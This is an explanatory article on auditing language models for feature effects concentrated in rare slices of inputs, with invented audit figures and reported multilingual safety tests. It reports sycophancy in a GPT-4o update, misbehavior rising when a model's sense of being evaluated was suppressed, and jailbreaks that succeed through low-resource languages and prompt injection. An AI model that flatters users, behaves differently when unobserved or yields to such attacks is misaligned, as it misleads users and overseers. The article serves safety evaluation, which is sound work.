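# Feature Effects Concentrated in Rare Groups of Inputs: How to Find, Measure and Report Them

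## Average effects, conditional effects and slices

A behavioral audit of a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, measures what the model does across a set of prompts. One common design tests a single property of the prompt. For example, to find out whether a model breaks its safety policy more often when the user claims to be a professional, an auditor runs the same prompts with and without the claim, scores the answers, and compares the two violation rates. If the rates match, the claim made no difference on average across those prompts, but it may still have changed the model's behavior on some of them.

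A user's claim to be a doctor could greatly change a model's answers to a few prompts, such as medical questions in a language for which the developers had little training text, while leaving its answers to nearly all others unchanged. So an audit has to test where a property of the prompt changes the model's behavior as well as whether it does. Statisticians have long studied this problem, which they call heterogeneity, mostly for drugs and social programs. In *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) extend this work to AI, where good aggregate results can coexist with poor performance for rare users or less represented languages. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) similarly warn that when developers train on human preference data, averaging over users with different aims may mask causal relationships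 that hold within each group.

### Features and behavior

A *feature* here means a property that an auditor can switch on or off while holding everything else fixed. The *behavior* is a response's score, which in the simplest case is 1 if the response breaks a safety policy and 0 if it does not.

An *input feature* is a property of the prompt, such as a claimed profession, a patient's gender or a polite tone. In text, we can only approximately hold everything else fixed when we change one feature, because an edit that changes the patient's gender also changes the wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing a sentence changed the answer 14.1% of the time, so the swap was not good evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

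An *internal feature* is in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes from the text at each of its layers. One tool for isolating such features is the sparse autoencoder, a small additional network. As *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) sets it out, the autoencoder takes the activations $h$ at one layer and approximates them as

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_f z_f\, d_f ,$$

where $b$ is a constant, $d_f$ is a fixed direction belonging to feature $f$, and $z_f$ measures how strongly the feature is present (for most features, on any given text, it is zero). To switch feature $f$ on, a researcher adds $d_f$ to $h$ while the model is running and compares the outputs before and after. Effects of internal features can be as uneven as those of prompts: when Anthropic suppressed its Claude Opus 4.6 model's internal representations of being under evaluation, misbehavior rose mainly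 in cases of misuse and harmful instructions, according to the passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

### From a single prompt to the average

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer on one run and an unsafe answer on the next. Each prompt $x$ has a probability of the behavior without the feature, $p_0(x)$, and a probability with it, $p_1(x)$. The *per-prompt effect* is the difference, $p_1(x) - p_0(x)$. A single run in each condition gives only a crude estimate of +1, 0 or −1.

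Medical researchers can't get even that crude reading, because a patient either takes the drug or doesn't, and nobody observes the same patient both ways. With a language model, the auditor can run both conditions on the same prompt. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), which used a GPT model to simulate survey respondents, lists this among the biggest advantages of the method.

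The *average effect* is the mean of the per-prompt effects over all inputs. A *conditional effect* is the mean over inputs with given characteristics. Bi and colleagues write both as one formula,

$$\tau(V) = \mathbb{E}\{Y(1) - Y(0) \mid V\},$$

in which $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are the outcomes with and without the feature, $\mathbb{E}$ is the mean, and $V$ is whatever information the analyst chooses to condition on. If $V$ is empty, the formula gives the average effect. If $V$ records which group an input belongs to, it gives one effect per group, and any variation inside a group drops out. Richer information preserves more of the variation but makes the effects harder to estimate.

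A *slice* is a subset of inputs that someone can describe, such as medical questions in Swahili, and its *slice share* is the fraction of all inputs that falls in it. Suppose the slices do not overlap and together cover every input. Then

$$\text{average effect} = \sum_{\text{slices}} \text{slice share} \times \text{conditional effect}.$$

This is an identity and needs no assumption about the model, but effects must be measured as differences between probabilities, because ratios do not average this way. The choice of scale also determines which slices look unusual. In an example from Hernán and Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), treatment raises a risk from 80% to 90% in one group and from 10% to 20% in another. The risk rises by 10 percentage points in both groups, but it grows by an eighth in the first and doubles in the second. Hernán and Robins advise reporting both absolute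 risks for every group, so that readers can work out either measure.

### An invented audit

The audit below and all its numbers are invented. The feature is the user's claim to be a professional, and the behavior is an answer that breaks the model's safety policy.

| Slice | Slice share | Rate without the claim | Rate with the claim | Conditional effect (points) | Contribution to the average (points) |
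|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 99.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| English medical prompts | 0.8% | 6% | 1% | −5 | −0.04 |
| Medical prompts in a low-resource language | 0.2% | 2% | 42% | +40 | +0.08 |
| All inputs | 100% | 0.151% | 0.191% | | +0.04 |

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training. In that language, the claim raises the model's rate of policy violations on medical prompts from 2% to more than 40%. Across all inputs, it raises the rate by 0.04 percentage points, or four extra violations in every 10,000 answers.

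The pattern is plausible. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) reports that a claim to be a supreme court's legal counsel raised one small model's refusal rate from 1.1% to 19.3% on French court texts, but only from 0.8% to 2.5% on German ones.

Out of a million inputs, the model breaks its policy 1,510 times if no user makes the claim and 1,910 times if every user does. Medical prompts in the low-resource language make up only 0.2% of the inputs. They account for 40 of the 1,510 violations without the claim and 840 of the 1,910 (44%) with it.

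### Dilution and cancellation

The effect shrinks from 40 points to 0.04 mostly because of *dilution*. The slice is small, so its effect has little weight in the average. On its own, a 40-point effect in 0.2% of inputs adds 0.08 points to the average.

This problem is familiar in online experiments, where many users never reach the page or button under test. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) describes how including those users dilutes the overall effect. The usual remedy, which *Zero to Hero* (2021) calls trigger-dilute analysis, is to estimate the effect among the users whom the change could have affected and then scale it down to the whole population. This is the averaging identity with the effect set to zero for the slice of users whom the change could not have affected. A website's engineers can set it to zero because they know who never saw the button,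 but an auditor of a language model has to find out which prompts the feature affects.

Dilution can also make a program that works look ineffective. A large experiment in Oregon found that Medicaid, the American public health insurance program for people on low incomes, had no significant effect on blood pressure. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) reports that a later analysis found a subgroup whose blood pressure did improve, largely people who had previously spent little or nothing on health care.

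The remaining loss, from 0.08 points to 0.04, is due to *cancellation*. The claim makes the model safer on English medical prompts, and this improvement offsets half of the damage in the low-resource language. Hernán and Robins give a more extreme example, also with made-up data, in which a heart transplant raises the risk of death by 20 points among women and lowers it by 20 points among men. Women and men each make up half of the population, so the average effect is exactly zero. They think exact cancellation is probably rare. Partial cancellation occurs more easily, and it can result from pooling models as well as inputs. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), language effects that ran in opposite directions in different models weakened when the results were pooled.

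The average effect depends on the slice shares, so it can change while the model stays the same. Suppose the low-resource medical slice shrank to 0.1% of inputs, with ordinary prompts taking up the difference. That slice would then contribute +0.04 points and the other medical slice −0.04, so the average effect would be zero. If the developer launched the product in a country where that language is common and the slice grew to 2%, the average effect would be +0.76 points. The effect inside the slice is +40 points in all three cases. An auditor who reports an average effect should therefore say which mix of inputs it applies to.

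Slices are averages too, so dilution and cancellation can also occur inside them. An auditor who sorted the prompts by topic alone would combine the two medical slices and see the violation rate rise from 5.2% to 9.2%. That 4-point rise might well prompt a closer look, but it fits neither slice, because the rate falls for the English prompts and rises ten times as much for the others. Jeong and Namkoong (2020), in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*, found a reversal of this kind in survey data on Medicaid and doctor visits. Among Hispanic US citizens, the sign of the estimated effect depended on whether people held a professional degree.

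### What a random sample would show

A real auditor doesn't know the true rates used so far and has to estimate them. Suppose the auditor draws 10,000 prompts at random and samples one answer to each prompt with the claim and one without. These are called *paired runs*. On average, the auditor will count about 15 violations without the claim and 19 with it.

A gap of four violations is too small to distinguish from chance in this sample. For each pair, the difference in outcome is −1, 0 or +1, and its variance is almost exactly the chance that the two answers disagree. If the two answers are independent within each slice, that chance is about 0.34%, so the standard deviation of a single difference is about 0.058, the square root of 0.0034. Averaging over 10,000 pairs divides this by 100, giving a standard error of about 0.058 percentage points, which is larger than the effect of 0.04 points.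 A typical result would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.07 to +0.15 points, and the auditor would report no detectable effect.

More data would help, but slowly. To have an 80% chance (80% *power*) of detecting the average effect at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.00337}{0.0004^2} \approx 165{,}000$$

pairs. After all that work the finding would be an increase of 0.04 points, which few people would act on. If the auditor instead drew 200 pairs from medical prompts in the low-resource language, the expected result would be +40 points with a standard error near 3.6. Nobody would mistake that for noise.

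The original 10,000 pairs already contain much of this evidence. About 20 of the prompts will come from the low-resource medical slice, and the auditor can expect around eight violations among them with the claim and usually none without it. Anyone who tabulated that slice separately would probably notice the difference. The English medical slice is harder because its roughly 80 pairs give a standard error of 2.9 points, which is too large to establish a 5-point drop. This fits the standard complaint about clinical trials, repeated by Bi and colleagues, that a study large enough to measure an overall effect is often too small to measure effects in subgroups, and that testing many subgroups produces false alarms. A 40-point effect is large enough to detect even with little data, but false alarms are still a problem if the auditor looked through hundreds of slices before finding it.

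Smaller tests may contain no evidence. A random test of 1,000 prompts includes two from the low-resource medical slice on average, and has a 13.5% chance ($0.998^{1000}$) of including none. Even with the claim switched on for every prompt, there is a 43% chance that the test finds no violation from that slice.

### Effect slices and error slices

Many existing tools look for groups of inputs on which a model performs badly. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) defines slice discovery as finding coherent groups of examples that a model tends to get wrong. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) adds the requirement that the slice's error rate exceed the overall error rate by more than a chosen threshold. A slice that meets this condition is an *error slice*. An *effect slice* is one where a feature changes behavior unusually strongly. A slice can be one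 without being the other. For example, if a model breaks its policy on 30% of a group of prompts whether or not the user claims a profession, that group is an error slice but not an effect slice for the profession claim.

Experiments on people show that choosing whom to treat by baseline failure, rather than by the size of the effect, can give much worse results. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) studied reminders to renew financial aid in an experiment with over 53,000 New York community college students. The reminders worked best on students with middling chances of applying, and targeting those least likely to apply on their own did very poorly. Inoue describes a similar result for intensive blood pressure treatment. Choosing patients by their predicted benefit reduced cardiovascular risk by an average of 9.36 percentage points, compared with 1.65 points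 when patients were chosen for high blood pressure. Baseline failure may still be a useful guide in other cases, but its relation to the size of an effect can vary and has to be tested.

In the invented audit, the baseline failure rate is a poor guide to the claim's effect. Suppose the auditor searches for error slices using only the answers without the claim, and sets the threshold at 5 percentage points above the overall rate of 0.15%. The search would flag English medical prompts, which have a violation rate of 6%, even though the claim makes the model safer on them. It would miss medical prompts in the low-resource language, where the claim raises the violation rate from 2% to 42%.

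## Choosing slices in advance: languages, jailbreak contexts and high-stakes domains

To find where a feature changes behavior, an auditor has to make paired runs within many groups of inputs. The most direct way to choose these groups is to list them before testing.

The list of slices starts from reasons the model might react differently to the feature. The prompt may be in a language with little training text, or the user may be trying to get around the safeguards. A bad answer may do more harm on some topics than on others. The test may be simpler than real use. Some of these conditions may matter only in combination. In the invented audit, for example, the claim is dangerous only on medical prompts in the low-resource language.

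For each of these reasons, the auditor writes down the slices to test, with rules clear enough that two people would sort the same prompt the same way. The rules should cover borderline cases, such as whether a question about a dog's painkillers counts as medical. The auditor should settle the rules before seeing any results, because anyone who draws the boundaries afterwards can usually find some group in which the feature seems to matter.

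The same property can be a slice in one test and the feature in another. For example, an auditor studying the profession claim can slice the results by language, while one who runs the same prompts in English and French is testing language as the feature and can slice by topic. Much of the published evidence comes from tests that treat such a property as the feature, or from simple comparisons of failure rates between groups. This evidence can suggest where to test the profession claim, but it can't predict the claim's effect there.

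### Languages

Singapore's AI safety institute led an exercise in which government bodies from eight countries and the European Union tested whether two models' safeguards held up in ten languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes announced the exercise in February 2025 in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, and Vij, Chua and colleagues give the full results in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026).

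The models were Mistral Large and Gemma 2, whose weights anyone can download. The testers started from 699 English prompts in five harm categories: jailbreaking, privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. They produced over 6,000 new translations, partly by machine, and had native speakers check them. Another language model, and then human annotators, judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. The human verdict prevailed where the two disagreed.

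On average across languages, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Results tended to be slightly worse outside English, including in Mandarin and Japanese, but every language was within about 10 to 15 points of English. Privacy was an exception, with English scoring about 8 points below the best other language for one model and about 14 points below for the other.

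The French results show cancellation in real data. French and English scores differed by only about 1 point when averaged over all the tasks. On one dataset's prompts about private information, both models did 6 to 8 points better in French. On prompt injections, in which an attacker plants instructions that conflict with the ones the model is supposed to follow, both did 8 to 10 points better in English.

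Comparisons between languages also depend on which prompts each language received. Neither the Cantonese nor the Farsi test included jailbreaks, though the Cantonese test did cover privacy and intellectual property. Since the models did best on intellectual property in most languages and worst on jailbreaks, an overall score for Cantonese would look too high next to one for Japanese. A fair comparison uses the same prompts in both languages.

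#### Who grades the answers

Grading can create or hide a gap between languages. The judge model and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including English, they disagreed on 5% or fewer. Some of this disagreement was about whether an answer counted as a refusal, which matters less for safety. In French, humans and the judge agreed on acceptability 97% of the time.

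In Japanese, though, the judge missed many unsafe answers. Out of 400 answers from one model, the human annotators found 81 unacceptable and the judge found only 41, all of them among the 81. For the other model, the humans found 30 and the judge 11. So the judge put the two failure rates at about 10% and 3%, while the humans put them at about 20% and 7.5%. Across the exercise, the judge and the humans disagreed most often on answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. The judge often accepted these answers because of the warning.

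Errors like these would distort a measured effect as well as a failure rate. If a judge missed half of the violations in the invented audit's low-resource slice, the rate would seem to rise from 1% to 21%, and the measured effect would shrink from 40 points to 20. The human labels also have flaws. Most languages had few annotators, the Japanese team could see the judge's verdicts while labeling, and four Korean reviewers often disagreed with each other.

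#### What a language slice contains

One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, and a model tested in Japanese answered 62% of one dataset's prompts in English. Other answers to Telugu prompts were unrelated to the question, and many of these counted as harmless for that reason. A high safety score in a language slice may therefore mean only that the model didn't understand the requests.

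Translation can also change the request in a prompt. One English prompt was a request to forge someone's handwriting, but the Malay version used a word for "copy", which sounds more innocent. If a model answers the Malay prompt and refuses the English one, the choice of verb may be the reason. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a July brief from an industry body for AI developers, therefore favors test prompts written by native speakers. It adds that translated tests can miss harms that have no English counterpart. With prompts written from scratch, however, the auditor can no longer compare answers to the same prompt in two languages.

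#### Languages with little training text

The joint exercise included few languages with very little training text. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, extended testing to languages with less. They gave three small open models harmful requests in 18 languages, which they sorted into four tiers by the amount of training text available. They worded the prompts in several ways, and for each combination of language and wording they recorded whether the model mostly refused.

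In the top two tiers, the models mostly refused in 75% to 88% of the combinations. In the third tier (Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili), that share fell to 31% for two models and 50% for the third. The drop is abrupt, so an auditor who has tested Spanish, Russian and Korean can't assume that Turkish will be only slightly worse.

Each tier's figure is also an average, and Swahili did much worse than the rest of its tier. One model complied with 95% of the harmful requests that the researchers had simply translated into Swahili. These figures probably overstate the danger, because the benchmark counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a failure, even if it is useless to the person asking.

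Leading models once had gaps of this size. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies, including a 2023 experiment on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Translating harmful requests into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages.

Recent results look very different, at least in the languages that developers report. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports test results for seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The share of harmful requests that received a harmless response ranged only from 97.53% in Chinese to 98.06% in Hindi. English was second lowest, at 97.64%.

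The older Claude Opus 4.6 scored lowest in English, at 98.37%, and highest in Arabic, at 99.71%. The gap may partly reflect extra caution in Arabic, where the model also refused 1.09% of harmless requests, compared with 0.39% in English. Auditors comparing languages should therefore include harmless prompts as well as harmful ones.

Six of Anthropic's seven languages are in the top two tiers in *Minionese*, Hindi is in the third, and none is in the fourth. The list leaves out Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and every other language native to sub-Saharan Africa, along with Telugu, Malay and Farsi. Safety training may not carry over from one language to another, so the small differences are good evidence for speakers of the seven languages but weak evidence for speakers of others.

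Other test suites have similar gaps. The Frontier Model Forum notes that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the more than 7,000 languages spoken worldwide. Lemofouet and colleagues found that African languages have fewer such benchmarks than languages of other regions.

### Adversarial prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. In the joint exercise, jailbreaking was the weakest category in every language where it was tested, and the results were worse outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the two models gave acceptable answers only about half the time.

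When the Japanese team compared the two language versions, prompt injections succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, a difference of 37 points. Against the other model, the rates were 33% and 23%, a difference of 10 points.

The Korean team counted 127 cases in which the model's answers differed in substance between the two languages, so that an injection worked in one and not in the other. It worked only in Korean in 98 of those cases and only in English in 29. If language made no difference, the split would be close to even, and chance would almost never produce one this lopsided (about six standard deviations from even). Some of the 29 English-only cases may be luck, since the results came from a single run. Others may be prompts where the English safeguards really are weaker.

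"Jailbreak" is too broad to be a single slice. On the French prompts, both models resisted one kind of attack more than 90% of the time and another kind only 20% of the time, so an overall jailbreak success rate depends heavily on how many attacks of each kind the tester included. The Frontier Model Forum recommends reporting results separately for each language, harm category and method of attack, along with how often the graders disagreed. It also advises testing the model both alone and inside the finished product, so that if a harmful answer gets through, the developer knows whether the model, the filters around it or both failed.

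### Harm categories

Splitting results by type of harm can show where a difference comes from. On Anthropic's standard test of harmful requests, Claude Mythos Preview responded harmlessly 97.84% of the time, compared with 99.27% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes the difference almost entirely to requests about illegal and controlled substances, on which Mythos Preview failed to respond appropriately more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%.

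The averaging identity from the previous section gives a rough idea of the category's size. The overall gap is 1.43 points and the gap inside the category is more than 20 points. If the category explains the whole gap, then

$$\text{slice share} < \frac{1.43}{20} \approx 7\%.$$

This small part of the test would account for between two-thirds and five-sixths of Mythos Preview's failures. The 7% is a share of Anthropic's test set, not of its users' prompts, so the size of the overall gap depends on how many drug prompts the company chose to write.

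Anthropic had only just added this category, and its harder set of harmful requests doesn't include it. On that harder set, the two models scored 99.14% and 99.19%, a difference well within the margin of error. Anyone who relied on that set would have concluded that the new model was as safe as the old one.

Every failure counts equally in a failure rate, whether the model explains how to copy a film or how to culture a pathogen, so harm categories also need to be ranked by severity. An auditor can keep the most severe categories separate and decide in advance how large an effect would be unacceptable in each. For example, a 1-point rise might be tolerable for copyright but alarming for biological weapons.

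Severity can also depend on where the user lives. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a country with weak controls on access to biological materials, where an answer that would be low-risk elsewhere could substantially help an attacker. Sometimes local law removes the harm. One prompt in the joint exercise tested whether a model would infringe the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Cantonese answers were assessed under Canadian law, and the copyright expired in Canada in 2016.

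### Realistic settings

Most test prompts are shorter and cleaner than those a deployed model receives. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied what happens when a test becomes more realistic. They asked models to decide which job applicants to interview. The feature was the race or gender that the application suggested, for example through the applicant's name, and the effect was the difference in interview rates. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate.

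In a simple version of the task, these instructions kept the difference close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real employer would include: a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. For Mistral Small 24B, the difference rose from 2 points to 11 in favor of Black applicants. When the company described was Meta, the commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all developed differences of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favored Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

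The effect depended on combinations of details in ways that would have been hard to guess. The 6-to-9-point differences appeared when the commercial models had to answer only yes or no. When they had to explain their reasoning first, the bias disappeared. It came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (For this last test, the researchers had to replace Claude 4 Sonnet with an older version, because it rejected nearly everyone.)

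The researchers suspected that Meta's language about diversity was responsible, but when they removed it, the bias stayed about the same. An auditor can therefore find a slice where the effect appears by making the setting more realistic, and still not know which part of the setting causes it.

The reported differences are averages over four versions of the instruction not to discriminate. The largest average was 12 points, but the difference reached 15 for particular combinations of model, context and instruction. The researchers also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's race or gender changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so only the paired runs showed that they had affected the decision.

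The experiment was still simpler than real hiring. It generally left out detailed job descriptions and compared only Black with white applicants and men with women. But it suggests a practical method, in which the auditor first makes the paired runs with a prompt from the product as people actually use it, including the developer's instructions. If an effect appears, the auditor can remove one element of the prompt at a time to see which ones the effect depends on.

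The language of the prompts should also be realistic. The joint exercise used formal Farsi, although people may write to a chatbot in informal Farsi, which is substantially different. Lemofouet and colleagues point out that people in many African settings normally mix languages in one message. Safety researchers usually study language mixing as an attack, but an auditor should also include it among ordinary prompts.

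### High-stakes users

Some slices matter because of who is writing. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated how often its users show signs of serious distress or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. The last column below gives the expected number of such messages in a random sample of 10,000.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Expected in 10,000 messages |
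|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 1 |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 5 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 3 |

The same problem looks several times more common among users than among messages, so it should be clear whether a slice's share is of users or messages. Either way, these slices are too small to test with a random sample. A sample of 10,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing none with signs of psychosis or mania. But a slice with 0.15% of weekly users still includes 1,500 people per million.

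The shares are uncertain because the detector makes mistakes. Suppose it catches 99% of the messages with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million messages, about 100 show such signs. The detector would find 99 of them and also flag about 10,000 others. OpenAI compares this problem to medical testing for rare diseases, and warns that small changes in measurement can greatly change its estimates.

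For these reasons, OpenAI also tests its models on conversations chosen to be difficult. In more than 1,000 such conversations about mental health, an updated version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. These figures don't estimate how ChatGPT treats a typical user in distress. OpenAI separately estimates that in real use, the update reduced unsatisfactory responses in challenging mental health conversations by 65%.

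According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built the new mental health and emotional reliance tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling ideally. Such cases are useful for measuring progress on known failures but poor for finding conversations that the old model handled well and the new one handles badly, just as a search for error slices can miss an effect slice. An auditor comparing two versions of a model also needs difficult cases that the older version got right.

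Longer conversations can reveal differences between models that single messages don't. When Anthropic tested single messages about suicide and self-harm, Claude Mythos Preview, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 all gave harmless responses 99.4% to 99.6% of the time. In conversations of several turns, they responded appropriately 94%, 76% and 64% of the time, respectively. The two tests use different grading standards, so each model's drop doesn't measure the effect of a longer conversation, but the gap between the models grew from at most 0.2 points to 30. The conversation test was small, with a margin of error of 14 points for Opus 4.6, though Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview's improvement over Opus 4.6 was statistically significant.

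Even a good list of slices doesn't help if no test measures the behavior that goes wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users had at the time, and it became noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. The following month, it said that its standard tests had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, though some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release was specifically for sycophancy.

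### Choosing among combinations

Testing one condition at a time can hide an effect that depends on two, because inputs that meet only one condition dilute it. In the invented audit, splitting by topic alone showed a rise of only 4 points instead of 40. If 1% of all inputs are in the low-resource language and a fifth of these are medical, splitting by language alone would show a rise of only 8 points.

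Important combinations of conditions need their own tests, because the effects of separate conditions don't always add up. *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound* (Addagada, 2026) reports a small pilot on two models in which an adversarial format combined with a lower-resource language usually succeeded less often than the format alone. In the hiring experiments, too, the same company description produced a bias in some prompts and not in others.

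The number of possible slices is a problem. Ten languages, five harm categories, four adversarial contexts and three degrees of realism make 600 combinations. With 200 pairs in each, the auditor would need 120,000 pairs and people able to check the answers in all ten languages.

One way to rank the combinations is to estimate how much harm the feature could cause in each:

$$\text{priority} = \text{slice share} \times \text{largest plausible effect} \times \text{severity}.$$

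The auditor has to guess the plausible effect from earlier tests, similar models or what is known about the training data. In the invented audit, suppose the auditor thinks the claim could change the violation rate by 5 points for English medical prompts and by 30 points for those in the low-resource language, where the model has had little safety training. With equal severity, the scores are 0.8% × 5 = 0.04 and 0.2% × 30 = 0.06, so the low-resource slice comes first even though the English prompts are four times as common. The guesses are crude, but they let others see and challenge the auditor's reasons.

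This formula works for ordinary users, whose mix of prompts the auditor can estimate, but not for attackers, because an attacker who finds a rare combination that works can use it every time. For adversarial slices, the auditor should leave out the slice share and rank by plausible effect and severity alone, perhaps adjusting for how easily an attacker could find the combination.

The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar distinction between languages. It suggests full testing for a group of high-priority languages, basic testing for more, and a minimum standard of safety for low-resource ones. The choice of languages for each level would depend on the number of speakers, the variety of scripts and language families, and how likely attackers are to exploit a gap. For jailbreak tests it recommends covering more languages, since an attacker can use a language that few customers speak.

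The ranking depends on guesses about which combinations matter, so some of the budget should go to combinations that nobody suspects. Software testers often use pairwise testing, which covers every pair of conditions at least once without covering every full combination. In the example above, 50 well-chosen combinations out of the 600 are enough to pair every language with every harm category, every harm category with every adversarial context, and so on. The method can miss effects that need three conditions at once. In the hiring study, a test with a company description and written reasoning would have found nothing if it left out the instruction to accept only the top 10%.

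The auditor could also test all 600 combinations with 20 pairs each, then retest the suspicious ones. The first round takes 12,000 pairs, only slightly more than the random sample of 10,000 that was likely to show no detectable effect. If the auditor retests every combination where prompts with the claim produce at least three more violations than prompts without it, this rule would flag the low-resource medical slice, where the rate rises from 2% to 42%, about 99% of the time. If the claim had no effect anywhere and the violation rate were 2% throughout, the rule would flag about three of the 600 combinations by chance, and retesting them with new prompts would probably show no effect.

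A quick screen like this can detect only large effects. It would almost never detect that the claim makes the model 5 points safer on English medical prompts, because 20 answers without the claim would contain only about one violation.

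## Measuring a feature's effect inside a slice

A quick screen with 20 pairs would probably flag medical prompts in the low-resource language, but its margin of error there is about 23 points, so a 40-point effect could easily be measured as 20 or 60. To measure the effect properly, the auditor has to decide how to edit the prompts, how many to use, how often to run them and how to calculate the uncertainty.

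### Switching only the feature

In the invented audit, the simplest edit adds a sentence such as "I am a doctor" to each prompt. But this also makes the prompt longer and perhaps more formal, and it adds a medical word to prompts that had none. If the violation rate rises, any of these changes could be the cause.

It can help to test a third version of each prompt, with an added sentence of similar length and tone that claims no profession, such as "I am at home". Suppose the violation rate in the low-resource medical slice is 2% with no added sentence, 10% with the neutral sentence and 42% with the professional claim. Then adding a neutral sentence accounts for 8 points of the 40-point increase, and the claim accounts for the other 32. The auditor should also try several wordings of the claim, in case the effect depends on one phrase.

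Some features, such as civility, are spread through a whole text, so adding one sentence can't introduce them. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, had language models write replies to real texts while strengthening one internal feature by 25 different amounts. They measured how strongly the feature was present in each reply and compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth. Strengthening one feature can change others, so the two groups may also differ in tone or topic.

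The usual remedy is to compare texts that differ in the feature but are otherwise alike. Researchers often describe each text by its embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes its content. But a full embedding also captures the feature, so texts with the same embedding never differ in the feature and can't be used to measure its effect. Feldman and colleagues therefore predict each number in the embedding from the feature, subtract the prediction, and control for the remainder. They prove that the remaining bias is at most $2L\delta$, where $\delta$ limits how much texts with and without the feature still differ in other respects, and $L$ is how sharply the outcome responds to those differences.

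In their simulations, this gave much smaller errors than controlling for the full embedding. But the test favored the method, because they generated the outcomes from the adjusted embeddings. If every rewrite that makes a text more civil also makes it longer, no adjustment can separate the effects of civility and length, so the auditor needs some rewrites that change only the length.

### Running each prompt both ways

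*Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (Ruan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to predict each clinical trial patient's outcome under the treatment they did not receive, then corrects for the predictions' bias. With paired runs, an auditor can observe both outcomes instead of predicting one.

The auditor can also estimate the effect on a single prompt by repeating the runs. If the claim raises a prompt's chance of a violation from 2% to 42%, ten runs of each version give a standard error of 16 percentage points for the effect, and 100 runs of each reduce it to 5 points.

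For the mean effect in a slice, new prompts are usually worth more than repeated runs. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) separates the uncertainty in a score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from randomness in the answers. For paired differences, the same algebra gives

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma^2/K}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts, $K$ is the number of runs of each version, $\omega^2$ is the variance of the per-prompt effects, and $\sigma^2$ is the random variation in a single pair of answers. Extra runs reduce only the $\sigma^2$ term, but extra prompts reduce both.

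For example, the claim might produce the 40-point effect in the low-resource slice by raising the violation rate from 2% to 42% on every prompt, or by raising it to 82% on half of them and leaving the other half at 2%. With 200 prompts and one run of each version, the standard error is 3.6 points in both cases, and the auditor can't tell them apart. With 40 prompts and five runs of each version, the total number of runs is the same, but the standard error stays at 3.6 points only if the effect is uniform and rises to 6.7 if it is split. However, the auditor can now distinguish the cases, because a split effect would produce about four violations in five runs with the claim on half of the prompts and almost none on the rest. A reasonable compromise is to run most prompts once and a random subset several times.

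Repeated runs of the same prompt don't count as extra prompts. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an example with 20 tasks, each run 20 times. Treating the 400 results as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 points, while the correct figure is 7.3.

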